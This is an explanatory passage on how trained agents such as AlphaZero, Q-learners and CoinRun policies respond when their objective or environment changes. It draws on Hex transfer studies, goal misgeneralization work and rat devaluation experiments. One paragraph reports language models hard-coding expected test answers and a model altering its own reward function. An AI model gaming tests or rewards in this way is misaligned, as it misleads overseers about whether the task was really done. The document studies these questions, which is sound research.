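This repair breaks the test's condition that the weights stay frozen, and it requires new games. Relabelling the old games by swapping +1 and -1 would only teach the network the negated value. The new games must come from players that pursue the new objective. The program cannot yet do this well, so training has to alternate between playing and learning, as it did the first time.

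A further difficulty is that the network's value and policy outputs share most of their layers. Freezing the shared layers limits the new value output to features that were useful for the old objective. Retraining them also changes the policy output, although nothing is training it to give good moves.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) made a more thorough change to give AlphaZero a second objective. They trained a team of chess players and rewarded each one for placing its pieces differently from the others. They added a third output to the network to predict this reward, and the search used a weighted mixture of this prediction and the original value at each leaf. They trained all the outputs together, so the policy could adapt as well.

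Retraining the policy in the ordinary way while keeping the old values could strengthen its preference for A. In the example, the search gives A 799 of 800 visits, so the training target for A is 0.999, higher than its prior of 0.95. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's initial preferences give the policy little new information. AlphaZero's training counteracts this by adding random noise to the priors at the current position, so that moves like B get more visits than their original priors would allow.

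Tamassia and Böhmer handled the mazes by searching deeper instead of wider. They set c to 0, kept the tree from one move to the next, and cut off branches that returned to a square already on the path. Their agents then found nearly optimal routes with small search budgets. This worked because the value network's estimates were wrong about the walls but right about the goal, so following them further eventually revealed the error. After a change of objective, the estimates point to the wrong goal, so in the example a search with c set to 0 would never try B.

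### Conventional chess engines

Engines such as Stockfish have no policy network, but they can also keep part of their old objective. Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version, which lost a 100-game match to AlphaZero without winning a game. It used a minimax search that skipped some branches, and a handwritten evaluation that added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. As with Shannon's formula, these weights would still favour the old objective after an experimenter reversed the score for checkmate.

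The old objective was also built into other parts of the engine. Its endgame tables listed the best move in every position with up to six pieces, and sometimes seven, computed backward from finished games. Under the misère rule, following the entries for king and queen against king would make the engine force checkmate and lose. Someone would have to recompute the tables, as with a stored solution of Connect Four. One of the engine's shortcuts assumed that making a move is nearly always better than passing, which is a poor assumption in misère chess because a player wins by leaving the opponent no legal move except checkmate.

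Such an engine has two advantages over AlphaZero after a rule change. It examined about 70 million positions per second, nearly a thousand times as many as AlphaZero, so it could reach more finished games. Minimax also passes a forced result up the tree unchanged, while AlphaZero averages it with other evaluations. The new rule should therefore affect the engine's play earlier in the game than it affects AlphaZero's, though still not in the opening.

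A person had to work out what the handwritten weights should be for the new game, but they were also easier to edit than a network's, since each had a known meaning. This advantage has largely disappeared because, as Zahavy and colleagues note, most contemporary engines, including Stockfish, have followed AlphaZero in using neural networks for evaluation.

Chess programmers routinely change an engine's objective slightly at the time of play. The "contempt factor" sets how much a draw is worth, so that an engine avoids draws against weaker opponents and accepts them against stronger ones. The reference page *Contempt Factor* describes a game from a 1990 computer championship in which the program Échec valued a draw by repetition at about +4 pawns and repeated the position although it had an almost won game. The new score for a draw took effect immediately, but the evaluation of unfinished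 positions had not changed, and it gave a nearly won game a lower score than a draw.

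## AlphaZero-style networks tested under changed winning rules

In 2021, Soemers and colleagues took AlphaZero-style networks trained under one winning rule and had them play under the opposite one. The games were Hex, in which players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and win by connecting their own two sides, and Misère Hex, in which making that connection loses.

### Hex and Misère Hex

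The researchers trained six networks, five on ordinary Hex at different board sizes and one on 11×11 Misère Hex. Each trained for 20 hours on 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores. Each network then played 300 games in each of the other variants, with its weights frozen, against the network trained on that variant. Both sides used a tree search with 800 simulations per move, twice as many as in training.

The search used the new variant's rules, so it scored finished games correctly. The network's input described the stones, the player to move and the last two moves, but not the winning rule, so the network gave every position the same value and priors in both games.

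The table shows how often the transferred network won in three of the variants.

| Network trained on | 11×11 Hex | 19×19 Hex | 11×11 Misère Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 Hex | 14.67% | 91.67% | 0.00% |
| 9×9 Hex | 56.33% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| 11×11 Hex | – | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| 13×13 Hex | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| 19×19 Hex | 0.00% | – | 0.00% |
| 11×11 Misère Hex | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |

Every Hex network lost all its games at Misère Hex, and the Misère Hex network lost all its games at ordinary Hex, including on the three board sizes not shown in the table. Neither game can end in a draw.

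We would expect this if the old priors and values mislead the search until it can reach finished games. An empty 11×11 board has 121 legal moves, so 800 simulations average fewer than seven per move, and none gets near the end of a game.

But a score of 0% doesn't establish that explanation. The networks from 13×13 and 19×19 Hex also lost every game at 11×11 Hex, which has the same objective they had trained for. They were probably just weaker players, because training is slower on larger boards and they got through less of it in 20 hours. The opponent at Misère Hex was also a specialist, so a network that pursued the new objective clumsily could have lost 300 games too.

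Results against weak opponents are more informative. The 19×19 Hex network was poor even on its own board, where it lost 275 of 300 games to a network trained only on 7×7. Yet the Misère Hex network won no games against the 19×19 network. One might expect a player that merely lacked skill at Hex to win occasionally, so this suggests that the Misère Hex network was still avoiding connections, although the unfamiliar larger board may also have contributed. There is no such evidence for the opposite transfer, because the researchers trained only one network on Misère Hex from scratch and had no weak specialist for the Hex networks to play.

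Soemers and colleagues could have filled this gap by testing the networks against a plain tree search with no network, as they did elsewhere in the paper. If a transferred Hex network also lost to that program at Misère Hex, it would be hard to argue that it had the right objective but too little skill. Game length would also help, because a program that still plays to connect its sides should lose Misère Hex early, with much of the board empty, while one that plays to avoid connecting, but does so badly, should last longer.

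### After another 20 hours of training

The researchers then trained each transferred network for 20 hours on its new variant and repeated the matches. In a second version, they first reset the last layers before the policy and value outputs to random weights. The table gives the results at Misère Hex against the network trained for 20 hours on Misère Hex alone.

| Starting network | Wins after 20 more hours | Wins with the last layers reset first |
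|---|---|---|
| 7×7 Hex | 56.67% | 87.33% |
| 9×9 Hex | 93.67% | 96.33% |
| 11×11 Hex | 98.33% | 93.00% |
| 13×13 Hex | 57.33% | 73.33% |
| 19×19 Hex | 3.33% | 0.67% |

The network from 11×11 Hex went from no wins to 295 out of 300, which shows that someone who already has the Hex network would do better to start from it than from random weights. The result doesn't show that learning Hex first is an efficient way to learn Misère Hex, because the network had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20, and the researchers did not train a network on Misère Hex for 40 hours as a comparison.

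Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the extra training time alone could not explain the 98.33%. In Diagonal Hex, a connection runs through cells that don't touch but have a single grid edge between them. The researchers also trained networks on this game for 20 hours, then on Misère Hex for 20 more. The one from the 11×11 board won only 23.00% of its games against the same Misère Hex specialist, despite having the same number of weights and the same 40 hours of training as the network from ordinary Hex. So what a network learns about ordinary connections seems to help it make them and, after retraining, avoid them.

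The network from 19×19 Hex won only 10 of 300 games, so after 20 hours of training on Misère Hex it was far weaker than a network trained for 20 hours from a random start would have been. This is negative transfer, where starting from old weights hurts learning on a new task. One possible cause is that a network with a poor policy for the new game generates poor training games. Resetting the last layers was meant to prevent this by making early play more random, but this network still played badly.

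Resetting the last layers helped the networks from 7×7 and 13×13 Hex, made little difference to the one from 9×9, and slightly hurt the one from 11×11. If the old objective were mostly in those layers, the reset should have helped every network. Because training could change every layer with or without the reset, these results can't separate the part of the network that recognizes connections from the part that rates them as good or bad.

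Each percentage comes from a single training run, and results can vary widely between runs. For the transfers from Diagonal Hex, the paper contains two sets of results, the second with the size of the hidden layers adjusted to match the target game. Networks for Diagonal Hex and Hex already had the same size, 222,464 weights, so the adjustment should have changed nothing, and the second set is effectively a repeat. The network from 7×7 Diagonal Hex won 48.67% of its games at Misère Hex in one set and 8.67% in the other. Given that gap, the difference between 57.33% and 73.33% in the table could easily be chance. The success of the 11×11 Hex network is better supported, because all four runs that started from 9×9 or 11×11 Hex ended above 90%.

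The benefit did not extend to transfer from Misère Hex to ordinary Hex. After 20 hours of training on 11×11 Hex, the Misère Hex network won 45.33% of its games against the Hex specialist, or 41.00% with the last layers reset. The Hex specialist may have been harder to beat, or Misère Hex may teach less that is useful for ordinary Hex, but the data are not enough to tell which.

### Smaller changes to the winning rule

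Soemers and colleagues also tried milder changes than inverting the winning rule. They designed Broken Line, a game in which players try to complete a diagonal line of stones. Two of its variants use a 9×9 square board, one requiring a line of five stones and the other a line of six. Without retraining, the network trained on lines of five scored 49.67% in the six-stone game against the network trained for it. In the reverse test, the six-stone network scored 47.17% in the five-stone game.

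These scores look like successful retargeting, but they are weak evidence. A player building a line of six passes through a line of five on the way, so many of the best moves are probably the same under both rules. Draws may also account for most of the result. The researchers do not state how they counted draws, but one of their Broken Line scores is 0.17%, which is half a game out of 300, so a draw apparently counted as half a win. A score of 49.67% could then mean 149 wins and 151 losses, or 298 draws and 2 losses. After further training, all six scores in these two variants were either 49.83% or 50.00%, which is easiest to explain if almost every game was a draw. (It could also happen if the first player always won and the programs took turns going first.)

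On a small hexagonal board, where lines are shorter, the networks did much worse. A network trained to make lines of three won 5.67% of its games when the rule required four. One trained to make lines of four won 19.33% when the rule required only three.

Changing which cells count as connected hurt frozen networks as much as inverting the rule did. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex won no games of ordinary Hex on any board up to 13×13. On 19×19 they won between 9.00% and 28.33% of games, but against the weak specialist. Further training often failed to fix this. After it, the network from 11×11 Diagonal Hex won only 6.33% of games at 11×11 Hex in one set of runs and 42.33% in the other, and the network from 13×13 Diagonal Hex still lost every game at 13×13 Hex in both.

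Soemers and colleagues suggest two explanations. The kinds of connection may be too different for the networks to reuse what they learned, or the value output may be badly calibrated because some variants of Diagonal Hex often end in draws and Hex never does. In either case, how large a rule change looks is a poor guide to how much retraining it will require. Misère Hex reverses the goal of Hex, but the same patterns still matter. Those patterns change in Diagonal Hex, even though the goal is the same.

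*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2023), the journal paper that replaced the 2021 preprint, presents the method as a baseline for transfer between any two games in Ludii, the system that supplied the rules. A short summary under the same title (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) describes 150 pairs of variants from nine games, with the same 20 hours of training and 20 of retraining. It reports many successful transfers without retraining, along with cases of negative transfer. It also treats any zero-shot score substantially above 0% as arguably some degree of success. That standard is reasonable for judging whether skill can be reused, but low for deciding whether a program has taken on a new objective.

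### The same objective on a changed board

A network can also fail when the objective stays the same. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) designed a game on a 7×7 grid in which players try to get four in a row and a brick blocks one square. The first player can force a win wherever the brick is. They trained an AlphaZero program for two weeks with the brick in the centre, then tested it as first player against a minimax program with a handwritten evaluation.

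With the brick in the centre, AlphaZero won all 100 games, even when it played from its policy without searching. After the researchers moved the brick one square diagonally, AlphaZero lost all 100. Raising its search from 100 to 1,000 simulations per move did not change the result. The objective was still four in a row, and a winning sequence that Tan and Motani give for the central brick still works with the brick in its new position. The program lost because the position was unfamiliar, so unfamiliar positions could also explain a score of 0% after a rule change. In Misère Hex the empty board looks the same as it did in training, but a specialist that avoids connecting will soon steer the game into positions that rarely arise in ordinary Hex.

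The 100 losses may also be less independent than they appear. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that AlphaZero plays almost deterministically when its search budget is fixed, so repeated games between the same two programs can be nearly identical. Tan and Motani's broader test doesn't rely on one position. They placed the brick on each of the 49 squares in turn and played ten games for each, again with AlphaZero moving first.

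| Brick positions in training | Wins out of 490, 100 simulations per move | Wins out of 490, 1,000 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 (28.4%) | 364 (74.3%) |
| 2 | 306 (62.4%) | 415 (84.7%) |
| 3 | 443 (90.4%) | 483 (98.6%) |

Ten times as much search rescued many of the games that the first program would have lost, although not those with the brick in the original test position. Training with more brick positions helped even more at the smaller budget. Plain tree search with random playouts did better than the AlphaZero program in that test position, winning 51 of 100 games against the minimax program with 10,000 simulations per move. (Tan and Motani report identical scores for both brick positions in every match among the plain tree search and minimax programs, including 70–30 and 15–85. Separate samples would rarely agree so exactly, so they may have played these matches only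 once.)

Varied training worked because the network's input includes the brick. It would fail for the Hex networks built by Soemers and colleagues because their input doesn't include the winning rule. If such a network were trained on a mixture of Hex and Misère Hex games, its value output would approach an average of two nearly opposite results.

The maze study by Tamassia and Böhmer also kept the objective and changed the surroundings. Standard AlphaZero failed after both gaps switched sides, but a variant that searched more deeply succeeded. The programs received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, reduced by 5% for each step, and nothing if they took more than 100 steps. A direct route of 14 steps was worth 0.95^14, or about 0.49. The researchers trained ten networks for each maze and ran each network ten times in every altered maze, at a range of search budgets.

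The constant c, which sets how strongly the search explores, was also tuned to get the best performance from standard AlphaZero. The best values were 0 and 0.1, well below the 0.5 used in training, so a deep, narrow search suited the changed mazes better than a wide one.

Deep search also needed the rule that cut off paths returning to an earlier square. Without it, performance fell to almost zero at every budget, because a program that walks into a wall stays where it is and incurs only the 5% reduction. If the network gives the square in front of a closed gap a value of 0.6 and the first square of a detour 0.3, a simulated path has to bump into the wall at least 14 times in a row before its end is worth less than the detour. In one test, a search without the rule built a tree of 512 positions, eight times the training budget, without exploring anything past the wall. With the rule, a search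 of the same size reached the goal repeatedly.

The other two changes, keeping the search tree from one move to the next and setting c to 0, helped less as the number of simulations per move grew.

None of this would help much in Misère Hex, where a deep search would follow the old estimates toward a connection that now loses. The rule against loops would also have no effect, since every move adds a stone and no position can recur. Tamassia and Böhmer wrote that the use of AlphaZero in changed test environments had received limited attention, and their experiments do not change the reward.

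### A chess rule that changes only the score

In 2020, DeepMind had most of what it needed for a cleaner experiment. Tomašev and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, used AlphaZero to explore nine alterations to the rules of chess. Eight change which moves are legal, for example by forbidding castling or letting pawns move sideways. The ninth changes the result of stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, from a draw to a win for the player who forces it. This alteration changes only the terminal reward and leaves the board and the moves the same.

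The researchers trained a new network from scratch for each rule change, using a million training steps of 4,096 positions each. This suited their aim of finding out what strong play would look like under each rule and whether the resulting game would be balanced. Their results therefore can't show how a network trained on ordinary chess would play under a new objective.

A retargeting test would keep the network trained on ordinary chess and change how the search scores stalemate. The program should then count a forced stalemate as a win once its simulations reach it, but the network would still rate as drawn many endings that the new rule makes winnable. Separate outputs for wins, draws and losses would not fix this, because the draw probability includes both stalemates and other draws.

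Such a test would need to start from endgame positions. Stalemate seldom matters early in a game, so most of the old network's opening moves would still be good, and results over whole games could hide its mistakes. When the newly trained programs played against themselves at one minute per move, White scored 51.1% with stalemate counted as a win and 50.8% under the ordinary rules.

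## Model-free agents after the reward is changed

AlphaZero's search uses the results of finished games, so a new winning rule can affect its play without retraining. A new reward cannot affect a model-free agent's play in this way, because only the agent's training algorithm uses the reward.

### Where the reward goes during training

Q-learning, one of the standard methods, stores a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This number estimates the future reward for taking a in s and choosing the best actions from then on. After each action, the algorithm corrects one stored number:

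Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) - Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far the stored Q value moves toward the new estimate. During play, the agent takes the action with the highest Q value. All these values were learned from the old reward, and r appears only in the update.

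Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy network directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, makes this change for each action taken:

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ takes action a in state s. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and G is the discounted reward collected from that action onward. The reward thus sets only the size and sign of each push on the weights. Once training stops, G has no further effect, and the network may not contain even a prediction of reward.

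### A corridor with two exits

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with an exit at each end. The left exit pays 4, the right exit pays 2, and γ is 0.9. After training, the left exit's reward drops to 1. These are the correct values before and after the change:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left, old reward | 4 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
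| Go right, old reward | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 2 |
| Go left, new reward | 1 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Go right, new reward | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2 |

The reward change switches the best move in every cell from left to right. A planner with a correct model computes the values in the last two rows and immediately goes right. A Q-learner with frozen values still has those in the first two rows, so it keeps going left.

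If learning continues, the Q-learner eventually recovers. Suppose α is 1, so that each update completely replaces the stored value, and every run starts in cell 3. On the first run after the change, the agent walks left, leaves and receives 1. This corrects only the value of going left in cell 1, because the earlier updates in that run used the old values of neighbouring cells.

The second run begins like this, with ties going left:

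| Move | Value updated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | Left in cell 3 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 2 to 1 | Left in cell 2 | 3.60 | 2.92 |
| 1 to 2 | Right in cell 1 | 3.24 | 2.62 |
| 2 to 1 | Left in cell 2 | 2.92 | 2.36 |
| 1 to 2 | Right in cell 1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 2 to 3 | Right in cell 2 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| 3 to 2 | Left in cell 3 | 3.24 | 2.62 |
| 2 to 3 | Right in cell 2 | 2.92 | 2.36 |

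In cell 1 the agent now turns back from the exit, because going right still has a value of 3.24. That value came from cell 2, whose value came from the reward of 4 that the exit no longer gives. The agent updates each cell's value from its neighbour's outdated one, so the values fall only gradually, through the discount. The agent won't take the right exit until the value of going left in cell 5 has fallen below 2, which takes seven factors of 0.9 (4 × 0.9^6 is 2.13, and 4 × 0.9^7 is 1.91).

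In this run the agent takes 45 moves to leave by the right exit, compared with three for the planner. By then it prefers right in all five cells. If it breaks ties by going right instead, it leaves after 27 moves but still prefers left in cells 2, 3 and 4.

REINFORCE can do much worse. Suppose the trained policy goes left with probability 0.99 in every cell. Starting from cell 3, the agent leaves by the right exit about once in 970,000 runs. In nearly all the others it collects a reward of 1, and because that reward is positive, the update makes going left even more likely. In cells 1 to 4, a single step right only delays leaving by the left exit, so left is the better move until the policy changes in cells further right. The correction has to begin in cell 5, which the agent hardly ever visits.

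Most practical methods reduce this problem by also training a value function, called the critic, and subtracting its estimate from G. The policy is then called the actor. In cell 1 the old estimate was 4, so a reward of 1 counts as -3 and going left becomes less likely right away. The agent still has to learn from experience what to do instead, and some methods need more experience than others.

### Whether a trained policy seeks reward

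In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a developer rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the robot's recognition of trash and the movements that pick it up. On Turner's account, the robot would come to value the reward signal itself only if computations about that signal were already guiding its actions. His argument counts against describing the Q-learner as an agent that wants reward and is slow to notice that the reward has changed.

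Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favour agents that seek reward over agents that seek something that always comes with it. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the training environment, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Theorems guarantee optimal behaviour for some learning algorithms, but he argues that their conditions don't hold in realistic settings, where agents can't explore every action.

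Turner's conclusion is hard to dispute for the frozen corridor agent, since none of its inputs depend on the reward. The disagreement is about networks with memory or richer inputs. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum thread from October 2024, gives a counterexample with two levers, one paying 1 and the other 0. A network with no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the payoffs are swapped. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times ("say 5") and then switches to the other, even though its weights are frozen.

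This is a thought experiment based on known results, and the five is only an illustration. It shows that a model-free training algorithm can produce a network that responds to a changed reward. But the designer had to include the rewards in what the agent observes, and the network could hardly have learned to expect swaps unless they occurred in training. An agent that receives a description of its goal can respond to a change without first collecting disappointing rewards.

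Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, but added that he wouldn't expect a tree search with learned leaf evaluations to optimize reward either. Another answer in the thread claims that AlphaZero does optimize reward, because its search picks moves by their estimated results. That answer also says AlphaZero plays sampled games to the end, but it was its predecessor AlphaGo that did this. In misère chess, Turner would be right about the opening and the other answer about the ending.

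Turner returned to the argument in December 2025, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Language models trained by reward had been caught writing the expected answers to software tests into their code instead of solving the problem. He regards this as finding an unintended solution to the task, not as pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also withdrew an earlier argument that a network can't have computations about reward early in training. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. One commenter doubted that the distinction matters much in practice,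 since the two kinds of model would behave alike except in the rare case where they could overwrite the reward.

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy mathematical model to study when training would favour reward-seeking. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because working out what gets rewarded helps in every task, while a habit such as picking up trash helps in only one. Training a network on a single board game is at the least varied extreme.

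### Moving the coin instead of changing the reward

In the corridor, the reward changed while the surroundings stayed the same. If coins in a video game likewise began to take points away, a frozen agent that had learned to collect them would go on collecting them. An experimenter can also keep the reward rule and move the rewarded object. A frozen agent then has a chance to adapt, because it can see where the object went.

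In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved a coin to find out which target a policy had learned. In CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

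Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random accessible spots and tested the agent without further training. It still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the training objective.

The proportion of coins collected can hide this result, because a player running to the right touches many coins by accident. In a repeat, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

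"Go right" and "go to the wall" would also have earned the same reward in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. However, the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and they were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. So the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned that the coin mattered. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates, which seems a natural approach, would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

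When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to follow them anywhere. Other environments needed more variation. In a maze where the agent had to reach cheese in the upper right corner, it kept relying on the location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

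*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes this by calling a level distinguishing if the true goal and a substitute for it require different behavior there. The share of such levels is α in training (not the learning rate here) and β in deployment. The risk is greatest when α is near 0 and β is near 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0, so the reward did not favor one target over the other.

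The 2023 repeat also describes a modified agent that turned back for coins it had missed. That agent kept learning in the test levels, although it received no rewards there, so its success doesn't show what a frozen policy can do.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the substitute goal was a means to the real one. The agent needed keys to open chests, but it earned a reward only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

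We might naturally say that such an agent has the goal of collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues test for a goal by asking whether some reward function explains the agent's path better than describing the agent as a mere device does. This test is about behaviour, so a policy with only an embodied goal could pass it.

### Chess networks that play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to play chess without search by estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. The networks learned to reproduce 15.3 billion such estimates, which Stockfish had made for positions from 10 million human games. The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It isn't strictly a model-free agent, because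 it learned from Stockfish's labels and received no reward. But it chooses moves as one would, by evaluating each legal move once and picking the one with the highest win percentage.

An experimenter could change one line so that the player picks the lowest-rated move. Ruoss and colleagues describe only players that look for the best move, but the altered one should lose to an ordinary opponent without any retraining. The training labels covered every legal move, including blunders, so the network has learned to rate bad moves as well as good ones. Its ranking doesn't have to be precise, because a player can lose without choosing the very worst move. A smaller version's ranking of all the legal moves matched Stockfish's only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

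The program might lose slowly, because the training labels sort win percentages into 128 bins and, by the paper's conversion formula, everything below about -13 pawns falls into the lowest one. Within that bin, the network has no trained basis for choosing between a move that allows immediate checkmate and one that only keeps the position hopeless. Ruoss and colleagues report the same problem at the top of the scale. When several winning moves fell into the highest bin, their program sometimes switched between plans and failed to win. They had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, and this fix would also have to be removed if the program were supposed to lose.

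The edit only works if the network has a value output. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that only predicts Stockfish's preferred move. The move this version rates least likely needn't be the worst one, because its training labels don't distinguish a slightly inferior move from a blunder. Lc0 has the same problem if it plays from its policy alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of Lc0's networks as reaching grandmaster level that way, though the paper's own match consisted of five wins against a player rated a little over 2100. Such networks may do some planning internally, but that doesn't give an experimenter a number to minimize.

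Picking the lowest value is also different from pursuing the opposite goal, as the corridor shows. Before the reward changed, going right had the lower value in every cell. An agent that always took the lower value would walk to the right exit and collect 2, when it could have stayed in the corridor forever and collected nothing. As with the negated values in Nim, each stored value assumes that all later moves serve the old objective. (After the left exit drops to 1, going right everywhere happens to be the best policy. An experimenter who tried this edit on the changed corridor would record a perfect result for a method that ignores the new reward.)

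In chess, an ordinary opponent hides the problem because it is trying to checkmate the program anyway. In the misère version, both sides try to get checkmated, so the opponent gives mate only when it has no other legal move, and the program needs pieces to force this. But a program that picks the move with the lowest win percentage gives its pieces away. It could easily end up with a bare king and draw, even though its network rates the position as almost certainly lost under the ordinary rule.

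The altered program would also reach positions that rarely occur in human games, where the network's estimates are less reliable. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a searchless network meant to produce moves for any board position, which might help. But its training moves also come from Stockfish, so they are still chosen to win at ordinary chess.

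## Measuring how much retraining a changed objective costs

An agent that keeps learning after its reward changes may eventually adapt, as the Q-learner in the corridor did when it left by the better exit after 45 moves. Counting moves doesn't show why an agent adapts slowly. Its stored values may still reflect the old objective, or the agent may learn everything slowly. Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats because they could not switch off the rats' learning during a test.

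### Making a reward unattractive

In outcome devaluation, experimenters make a food unattractive to an animal away from the lever that delivers it, then test the animal's lever pressing without giving it any food. A 1981 experiment did this with sucrose pellets.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of whether they pressed. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and a control group to dislike the free food. In the test, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls.

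The control group rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that rats press less after an illness. Both groups had learned to dislike one of the foods in the experiment, and the only difference was whether they had worked for that food. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within a session. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the controls disliked the free food about as much as the other rats disliked the earned food.

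Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, later showed why the test has to take place without food. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Immediately after drinking the solution, half the rats got an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The others got it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. When the sugar came back, they quickly cut down on both. If the experimenters had tested only with sugar, they would have missed that the first action was initially unaffected.

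The rats' failure to reduce the first action need not mean that they performed it out of habit. In a follow-up, some rats tasted the sugar again between the injection and the test, and these rats did reduce the first action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the rats had to discover by tasting that they no longer liked the sugar. (Other experiments, by Robert Rescorla, found an effect without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suggest that his rats' actions were closer to the food, with no panel to push before they could reach it.)

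Adams found in 1982 that long training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* lists many replications in animals and people. The cause may be that the rat stops experiencing a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets, rather than the number of presses itself. Dickinson argued in 1985 that this happens because a well-trained rat presses so steadily, and he cited evidence that a weak link also favours habits when training is short. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the reverse order in rats, a kind of learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation.

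### Belief and desire

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used this kind of experiment in 1990 to say when an animal's action counts as goal-directed. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarizes their proposal as two criteria. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). Devaluation tests for desire by changing how much the animal wants the food without changing what the lever did in the past.

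Experimenters can test for belief by changing what the action does. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal that came before food. The experimenters then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. The pigeon kept pecking, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that believed its pecks produced food should have abandoned that belief when food came only if it didn't peck. Instead, getting food without pecking made it start pecking again.

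Heyes and Dickinson did not regard such tests as decisive. If an animal's behaviour stays the same, either the behaviour is not goal-directed or the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. For example, switching rats from hunger to thirst, which might be expected to make them work harder for a sugar solution, changed how much they worked only if they had already had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that step would have wrongly concluded that the rats were not acting for the sugar.

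The two criteria also distinguish the agents in the corridor. The planner has a model of where each move leads and a separate number for the reward at each exit, so an experimenter can change either one. The Q-learner has only a value of 3.24 for going left from the middle cell, which combines the exit's distance and reward.

*The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* sets a stronger condition than the desire criterion: the agent must select its behaviour using an internal representation of the outcome it wants. Devaluation tests measure how often a rat presses a lever, so they can give only indirect evidence of such a representation.

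### Search and stored values in the same animal

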